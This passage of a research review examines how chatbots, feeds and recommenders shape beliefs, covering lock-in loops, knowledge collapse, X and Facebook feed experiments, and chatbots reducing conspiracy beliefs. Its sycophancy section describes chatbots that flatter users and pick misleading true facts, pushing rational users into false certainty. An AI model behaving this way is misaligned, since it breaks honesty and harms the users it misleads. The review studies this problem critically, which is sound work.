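Arghal and colleagues then add a company that can pay to make each tip more or less accurate. It cannot lie or cherry-pick, and everyone knows how accurate the tips are. But a company that only wants to fill the restaurant will sometimes make the tips less accurate. If the public already thinks the restaurant is 60% likely to be good, a tip that is right only 55% of the time can't change anyone's mind, so everyone goes in.

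### Confidence that feeds on itself

Unlike the shared adviser in the first example, chatbots learn from the people they advise, because developers train them on what people write and on which answers people prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this creates a loop in which people take opinions from the chatbot and developers train the next version on what those people say. The population may then end up confident in a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

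In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same number, such as the percentage by which vitamin D reduces colds. In each period every user makes one noisy measurement, and so does the chatbot. Users and chatbot also hear each other's current estimates and how confident each of them is. For one chatbot and N − 1 users, confidence changes like this:

q(user, t+1) = p(user, t+1) + λ₂ × q(chatbot, t)

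q(chatbot, t+1) = p(chatbot, t+1) + λ₁ × [q(user 1, t) + … + q(user N−1, t)]

Here p is the confidence (precision, or one divided by the variance) from a user's or the chatbot's own measurements, and q is the total confidence after adding reports from others. The weight λ₂ is how much users trust the chatbot, and λ₁ is how much the chatbot trusts each user. Each new estimate is an average of the user's or chatbot's own measurements and the reports from others, weighted by these confidences.

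A user mistakenly treats the chatbot's report as independent evidence when it partly consists of her own earlier opinion. She counts that opinion twice, tells the chatbot the result, and later hears it again. Each time around this loop, the recycled confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually outweigh it. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while independent evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest measurements dominate permanently. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of reaching the truth. They also ran 15 simulations at each of several values of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and all 15 at 1.1 settled on a false number.

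With 100 users, the loop is above the threshold if both weights exceed 0.1. Adding users lowers the weights needed for lock-in, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each member of a large group less, so even a billion users may not make lock-in almost certain. How the chatbot combines opinions matters even more. If it averages users' reports instead of adding them up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot's evidence more than their own. The result therefore depends on whether training treats a claim repeated by a million people as a million pieces of evidence or as one popular opinion.

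Qiu and colleagues also assume that users never talk to each other and never realise where the chatbot got its views. They acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that language models gain without human data, would work against lock-in.

The loop can also run without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article around the list. A chatbot that searches the web may later retrieve the article and treat it as a source. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, because a human wrote every word. Writers who all relied on Google's top results created a similar loop before chatbots existed, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

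To simulate lock-in with written opinions, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round, another copy read all the opinions and wrote a combined view. The 100 agents, told to treat that copy as an expert, then revised their own opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. The average opinion on whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equations predict agreement on a wrong answer, but they don't explain why that answer would be extreme. The shift to an extreme probably comes from how GPT-4.1-Nano rewrites opinions.

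### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations came from 167,062 people who used a site that mirrored ChatGPT over a year. The researchers used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. Their main measure covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

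If the loop exists, users' messages should become less diverse over time. On the main measure, messages became less diverse with GPT-4 but more diverse with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues also predicted that the trend in diversity would turn downward whenever the site switched to a newer model version, since developers had trained it on newer human data. The trend on the main measure turned downward at all three switches, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a fall in diversity after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

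The test's biggest problem is that it measures which subjects people bring up, not what they believe. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention much the same concepts. A user who asks only about one election for a month will look less diverse even if her opinions never change.

There were also only three switches, and anything else that changed around the same dates could explain the bends. A better version may attract people with different work to do. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity dropped, and they call for randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports differences between WildChat's users and users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warns that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. The mathematical models show that lock-in is possible, but the chat data provide little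 evidence that it has begun.

### Whose views a shared chatbot repeats

A shared chatbot can distort beliefs by giving some people's views more weight than others', even if nobody becomes overconfident. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a population in which everyone repeatedly adjusts their belief to a weighted average of the beliefs around them. Everyone eventually agrees, ideally on the plain average of what each person knew at the start.

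Segregation can give a majority group more influence over the final consensus than its share of the population. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and people are ten times as likely to have ties within their own group as across groups. The majority makes up 67% of the population, but the model's formula for the final consensus gives it 78% of the influence, because its members mostly hear one another. As the groups separate further, the majority's influence approaches 80%.

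The model then adds a chatbot that learns from current beliefs and feeds a summary back to everyone. If both groups rely on it equally and the majority supplies more than 80% of its training data by weight, the chatbot always makes the consensus worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but only when segregation is moderate. With fast updates, the chatbot learns from beliefs it has just influenced, and almost no choice of weights reliably improves on having no chatbot, though some choices do when updates are slow.

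"Reliably" is a demanding standard here, because the chatbot has to help at every level of segregation in a wide range and for every pattern of use. A chatbot that fails this standard could still help in most real societies. The paper also finds that several specialised chatbots always do better than none, partly because the set-up has each one learn only from a group with first-hand knowledge of its topic.

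### Knowledge collapse

People who can ask a chatbot may also stop finding things out for themselves. Peterson calls the result knowledge collapse, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which such a collapse can be total.

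*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) models decisions as needing both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case to turn out well. The paper gives the example of a doctor with a difficult diagnosis. By working through it, she learns about her patient and also a little about medicine that other doctors can use. An AI adviser that gets the diagnosis right saves her the work, and the patient may do better, but the profession learns less. The doctor has no reason to take this into account, since most of the loss falls on others.

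A hypothetical example shows when this leads to collapse. Suppose medicine has 100 units of shared knowledge, 10% of it becomes outdated each year, and doctors' work adds 10 units a year, so the total holds steady. AI advice then cuts the yearly addition to 5 units. If the addition stays at 5, shared knowledge falls until it levels off at 50 units. But people learn less from their own cases when they have less general knowledge to interpret them, so they may put in even less effort. If doctors add only 2 units a year once shared knowledge has fallen to 50, and 0.5 once it has fallen to 20, losses always exceed additions and shared knowledge falls to zero.

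Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that collapse happens if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. More accurate advice can therefore leave everyone worse off in the long run, and they suggest that regulators might deliberately make personalised recommendations less precise. In their model, tools that help people pool general knowledge always improve welfare.

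The main question is therefore how much effort people drop. The paper cites studies which found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics that ChatGPT covers well. Both findings fit the model, but fewer questions on Stack Overflow need not mean less knowledge if the missing questions already had good answers. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap. Real societies have older people who pass on what they know. They also have enthusiasts who would investigate vitamin D whatever a chatbot told them, and a few such people might keep knowledge above zero.

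In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption looks too pessimistic, since AI already helps scientists design new proteins, as the paper mentions. In an extension where AI generates some knowledge without human effort, general knowledge collapses to a low level instead of to zero.

Whether people check what they are told also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, an older result in which copying, though easier than learning for oneself, doesn't make a population more successful on average, because copiers depend on others to keep up with a changing world. The paradox remained when the simulation included an AI that tracks the population's average belief, but it disappeared when people could work things out for themselves after a copied answer failed.

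### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

A sycophantic chatbot creates a smaller loop, between itself and one user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a perfectly rational user would be safe in this loop. Such a user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

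Vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% sure of this. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two news items to choose from, and each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making it up if necessary. She believes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief accordingly. Each item multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are unsafe once the items supporting that view outnumber the others by 12.

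Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never reached 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it always flattered them. Even a chatbot that flattered in only 10% of rounds produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial one.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem without removing it. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, but the chatbot chooses between two, and 64% of the time at least one of them is misleading and available to a flatterer. With these numbers, a chatbot that always flatters but never lies will on average move a user towards the truth while she is less than 71% sure of the falsehood, and away from it once she is more sure than that. Three misleading facts in a row would take her from 50%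 to 77%. A real chatbot has far more than two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find a misleading one 99% of the time, so honesty about individual facts would offer very little protection.

Warning the user also helped. A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her could estimate how much it did so and discount what it said. She was most at risk from moderate flattery, because she soon noticed if a chatbot always agreed with her. A chatbot that flattered her using only true facts was harder to detect and misled her more often than one that made things up.

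These results depend on the user hearing about vaccines from nobody else for 100 rounds, and on how often real chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues for a range of 50% to 70%, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that chatbots in that study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who fell into delusions and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas were of great importance. Because the study selected people who had already been affected, it can't show how common such conversations are. It does suggest that praise, which Chandra and colleagues' equations leave out, matters alongside selected facts.

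Batista and Griffiths, who also tested their theory on 557 people, analyse a chatbot that gives examples fitting whatever theory the user proposes. They prove that the average belief across many users doesn't change, while each user becomes increasingly sure of the theory she started with. Users' beliefs therefore diverge, whereas they converge in the lock-in model, where the chatbot reflects everybody's opinions rather than one person's. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about personalisation, which they think replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

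### Loops in recommender systems

A recommender system also learns from each user's clicks. On the simplest account of filter bubbles, users' feeds narrow in different directions, so each user sees less variety and users have less and less in common.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, modeled such loops with Amazon products. They used language models to simulate about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender showed every shopper five items, the shopper picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. They compared two traditional recommenders, which score items much as a feed scores posts, with two generative ones, which use language-model methods to produce a code for the next item. A generative recommender is closer to a feed than to a chatbot because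 it doesn't write sentences or interpret evidence.

The range of product categories each shopper saw shrank in most tests, as the simple account predicts. But traditional recommenders also pushed different shoppers towards the same office products. By the last round, two shoppers using SASRec, the worst of them, shared roughly two of their five items on average, compared with about half an item for OneRec, the best generative recommender. Repeated retraining on everyone's clicks probably favours items that are already popular. A feed can therefore both narrow what each person sees and make different people's feeds more alike.

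Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally cause less narrowing. The toy data support this less clearly, since OneRec ended with slightly more overlap between shoppers than either traditional system. The recommendations were also for products such as staplers, which don't shape people's political views.

In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) simulated the opinions of 100 networked language-model agents as they discussed remote work for 200 steps. In some runs a recommender added connections between agents, and in others it showed individual posts to extra readers. It selected agents that shared many connections and, in half of the conditions, also had similar opinions.

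Opinions ran from −1 to +1, and the researchers measured polarisation by their variance, which can't exceed 1. The variance ended at 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Part of this increase came from agents reading more posts. When the researchers compared runs after equal numbers of posts read, the difference shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, while results varied from run to run by about 0.15. So the recommender had a modest effect at most, and opinions were already far apart without it.

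### When the people are language models

Some of the polarisation in that simulation came from the agents' own tendencies. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested three language models by showing agents single posts. After reading a more moderate post from their own side, agents became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. After a post from the other side, they moved further away from it in 27% to 40% of cases. One of the three models, GPT-4.1-mini, is from the same family as the model used in the lock-in simulation, so the same tendencies may explain why opinions there ended up at the extremes.

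*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones. In an earlier experiment, 341 participants had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 to 4, seen other people's ratings, and been able to change their own. The researchers gave 12 language models each participant's demographic details and a short personality profile, then put the models through the same steps.

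The initial ratings of 10 of the 12 models were distributed significantly differently from people's. Even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating. The models also changed their ratings more than people did and were more conformist. Among people, the correlation between how far a person's rating was from others' ratings and how much the person changed it was about 0.32. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for 8.

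Agents that conform too readily will agree sooner than people would, which makes lock-in look faster and more complete than in reality. Agents that harden their views when someone disagrees will exaggerate polarisation. A simulation can have both faults, and it is hard to tell in advance which will matter more. Larger models did not reliably do better in Proma and colleagues' tests.

Their comparison doesn't rule out better simulations. The personality profiles were thin, and earlier agents built from long interviews matched people's answers much more closely. The researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers. Two thirds of the statements were also false, so a model that answered accurately would have disagreed with more of them than the participants did.

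## Experiments that change the ranking of social media feeds

Since 2020, researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of Americans and then surveyed them about their political attitudes. In most of these experiments, attitudes moved by a few hundredths of a standard deviation or by too little to measure. The largest shift, about 0.12 standard deviations, came when people on X switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one. These results are the baseline for comparing how much chatbots and feeds change beliefs.

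### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments with a team of academics on two of its platforms, Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta could not block any results. The academics took no money from the company, and their lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text.

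In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, instead of a ranked one for three months. These users spent 21% less time on Facebook, according to a blog post by Dean Eckles, who worked for the company until 2017, *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*.

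The chronological feed also changed the mix of posts. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Sources on the user's own political side supplied 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the ranked one. Sources on the other side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7%, and sources without a clear leaning made up the difference. Even without ranking, nearly half of what people saw came from their own side, because they had chosen those friends, pages and groups.

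After three months, people with the chronological feed were about as polarised as people with the ranked one, both on issues and in their feelings about the other party. Their political knowledge did not change significantly either.

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software estimated to share a participant's political leaning. The study covered 23,377 people. On an average day, someone in the control group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources, while someone in the treatment group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. Many of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, so posts from sources with the opposite leaning rose only from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed. People in the treatment group also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they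 still saw.

None of the eight attitude measures, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on candidates and vote choice, was 0.056 standard deviations and less precise.

One likely reason is that the feed contained little politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, so much of what the researchers pushed down was presumably family news and the like. Extremely one-sided feeds were also uncommon. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their posts from their own side, though that was nearly 48 million of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users at the time.

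A related experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to Iyer, this reduced the amount of political news and the share of news from untrustworthy sources, but again did not significantly affect polarisation.

### Criticism of the Meta experiments

In 2020, an election year, Facebook made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to its news feed, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues, who tested the algorithm late that year, did not account for these changes. The changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the control group used, so the chronological feed looked worse by comparison than it would have in a normal month. A reader could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm filters out misinformation.

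This criticism is mainly about what people saw, but it also matters for the findings on attitudes. If the ordinary algorithm does polarise people, a comparison with an unusually tame version could miss the effect. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that the effects and timing of most of the 63 changes are not public, so outsiders can't work out how much the comparison would miss.

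Others object to Meta's role. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration from the inside, called the studies rigorous and transparent, according to Iyer, but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He described the arrangement as "independence by permission". UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) makes similar complaints about a later paper from the project. Twelve of its 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, all the measurements came from Meta's own systems, and the participants were volunteers. UTS also notes that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so what people saw on Facebook in 2020 is a poor guide to what they see there now.

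None of this suggests that anyone faked a null result, but some experiments were never run, which is a more serious problem. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than adding more of it, and they acknowledge that adding it might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them.

The effects may also have been too small to detect. Before he saw the results, Eckles predicted effects of 0.02 standard deviations or less on every survey measure. The standard errors were 0.01 or more, so the study often could not have distinguished a true effect of 0.02 from zero. He points to one significant result, a fall of 0.035 standard deviations in news knowledge among people with the chronological feed. He relied mainly on figures that the researchers had not weighted to represent all US users, which probably explains why his result differs from the published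 paper, which reports no significant change in knowledge.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's help. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between "For you", the ranked feed, and "Following", a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they normally used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for using the assigned feed and returning for the final survey, which 4,965 people completed.

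At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore switch the algorithm off for people who were used to it, as Guess and colleagues had done on Facebook, and also switch it on for people who weren't.

Switching it on increased engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions to the right:

- Conservative policy priorities, such as putting inflation, immigration and crime first, rose by 0.11 standard deviations.
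- The belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 0.08.
- Pro-Kremlin attitudes towards the war in Ukraine rose by 0.12.

An index combining all these questions rose by 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). These are intention-to-treat effects, but 85% of participants said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, so the effect on people who actually used it was about the same.

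Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change (estimated effect −0.004). People came to agree more with Republicans on several issues without feeling more Republican or disliking the other party more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too stable to change in a few weeks.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. The raw averages for all four groups show the pattern:

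| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

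After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held opinions close to those of people who had been using it all along. This is consistent with the algorithm having a lasting effect that appears fairly quickly, but it isn't proof, because people who choose the chronological feed differ from those who keep the default.

The estimated effect of switching the ranked feed on also comes from only about 1,200 people, because most participants were already using it. The confidence interval is therefore wide, and the true effect could be a third of the estimate. The finding that switching the ranked feed off had no effect comes from about three times as many people and is more precise.

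### Why the effect did not reverse

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasts because it changes whom people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, chronological and ranked. The ranked feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%). It also had more conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33%, compared with 32%).

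People who were new to the ranked feed started following some of the conservative activists they saw there. By the end of the experiment, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched to the ranked feed.

Someone who has used the ranked feed for years probably follows such accounts already. Switching to the chronological feed changes her feed a lot by removing posts from strangers, but she still sees posts from the activists she follows, which are the most likely to have influenced her. The same thing may have happened on Facebook in 2020. If so, the null result there shows only that removing the algorithm for three months doesn't undo any effects it had already had.

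Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 study, deactivation appeared to reduce votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Another possible explanation is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence with a ranked feed. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control. A direct test would switch the ranked feed on and then off again for the same people, which this experiment did not do.

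The opinion changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure. Democrats' views barely moved, even though the ranking changed their feeds more. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. Among Republicans and independents, this small increase may have persuaded people who were already receptive to conservative posts. If so, the ranked feed widened disagreement over policy without increasing dislike.

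In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the move to the right to ranking for engagement. He argues that conservative posts happened to draw more engagement in that setting, and that the same method could favour other politics elsewhere. The experiment took place about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and the company has changed its ranking formula many times since.

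The result complicates Dan Williams's claim that algorithms were never the main problem with social media, although the Meta experiments fit that claim well. If people keep following the accounts an algorithm once recommended, some of what looks like their own taste is a lasting effect of the algorithm.

### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Other researchers have kept the ranking and tried to improve it. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to raise or lower the rank of X posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten days of this changed affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees. Affective polarisation here is the gap between people's ratings of each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats and Republicans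 responded similarly, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

A feed can change how people feel about the other party within days, although switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not. The two results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while X's algorithm changes many things at once.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankers over a much longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose two themselves and found the other three through a competition. Participants installed an extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. Whenever someone opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts and sent the feed back. The server also received the control group's posts but returned them unchanged,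 so that the control group had the same delay as everyone else. The final sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

The table gives changes in standard deviations, with an asterisk where the result was significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | −0.015 | −0.025 |
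| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
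| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |

The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed when they pooled all five rankers. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Reported experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, got worse by 0.038. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and even the ranker that added news stories did not make people better informed.

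The fall in polarisation corresponds to about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer, from a starting gap of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the fall would undo about two and a half years of that rise. About half of the change came from people rating their own party lower, which some people would not consider an improvement.

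The evidence for this fall is fairly weak. The thermometer result is not significant at the 5% level. Only the combined index, which also includes questions about friendships across party lines, is significant. The estimate for the index is a little over twice its standard error, so it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten outcomes. But the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and the size of the fall is similar to Piccardi and colleagues' result.

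The figures for time spent look wrong. The paper's pooled results for all five rankers are almost identical to its results for the two bridging rankers alone, which suggests a copying error. On X, one ranker reduced use by half a minute a day, and a simple average across the five is an increase of about 0.13 minutes, not the reported 0.32. Four of the five did increase time on X, so a less hostile feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform.

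The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. It did not rerank their feeds on phones. Reranking feeds on every device could therefore have a larger effect than the experiment measured.

### What feed experiments miss

Almost everyone in these experiments had used the platforms before. If a feed shaped their opinions or choice of friends years ago, both the treatment and control groups carry that influence, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, but they call for experiments on new users. According to a comment in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, the null results don't show that social media never polarised anyone.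 Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can cover longer periods but lack random assignment.

The experiments also changed the feeds of very few people at a time. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, as Iyer notes, so the algorithm still affected her indirectly. Suppose a new ranker makes each user one degree less hostile, and that this changes her posts enough to make her readers 0.3 degrees less hostile. An experiment on a few thousand scattered people would measure one degree. If everyone had the ranker, each reduction in hostility would lead to another 0.3 times as large, for a total of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on, or about 1.4 degrees.

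People who post for a living or for an audience might change their behavior even more. If X stopped rewarding angry replies for 5,000 participants, a user who claims that doctors are hiding the truth about vitamin D would lose almost none of his readers and would keep writing the same way. If X did this for everyone, he would have a reason to write something else. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to add to the benefits of their rankers. That seems likely at first, but supplement sellers could later learn to sound compassionate, and a ranker that rewards compassionate posts would reward theirs too. Browser extensions can't test this because they reach only the people who install them. A platform could test it by changing the ranking for everyone in some countries or regions and leaving it unchanged in others.

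## Experiments in which chatbots try to change people's minds

Most of the feed experiments ran for weeks or months, while experiments on persuasive chatbots usually last one sitting. Researchers pay people to discuss a subject with a chatbot, instruct the chatbot to change their minds, and ask for their opinions before and after the chat. The effects are often ten times as large as those of changing a feed. But most participants would not have started such a conversation themselves, so these experiments measure how much a chatbot can change people's minds once they are talking to it.

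### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The treatment group then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with the model, which was given their reasons and instructed to argue them out of the belief. The control group discussed a neutral topic with the model, and both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

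In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. After the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group rated their theory as more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Participants in the first experiment showed no significant rebound in belief after ten days or two months.

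The standardised effects of 1.15 and 0.79 exaggerate the gap between chatbots and feeds. Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so the ratings were bunched together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the standard deviation had been 25 points, as it might be in a sample that included doubters, the same 16.8 points would be a standardised effect of 0.67, which is still very large for an eight-minute chat.

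Several teams have repeated the experiment. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* tested Claude, labelled "AI" for some participants and "human" for others, and concluded that chatbots persuade despite being seen as AI rather than because of it. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

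### Removing one ingredient at a time

The chatbot in these experiments is polite, tireless, apparently neutral and full of facts, and any of these features could explain the result. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time in two new experiments with 2,193 people.

| Version | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (1,290 people)** | |
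| Original dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chat presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (903 people)** | |
| Original dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
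| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence clearly did worse than the original dialogue in the first experiment. In that version the model used more stories and appeals to empathy and still called the theory false, but belief in the theory barely changed.

The other comparisons are less conclusive. Each could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so they could have missed a modest contribution from politeness or apparent neutrality. The single message was probably less effective than the dialogue. Costello and colleagues estimate that it kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a range from 58% to about 100%.

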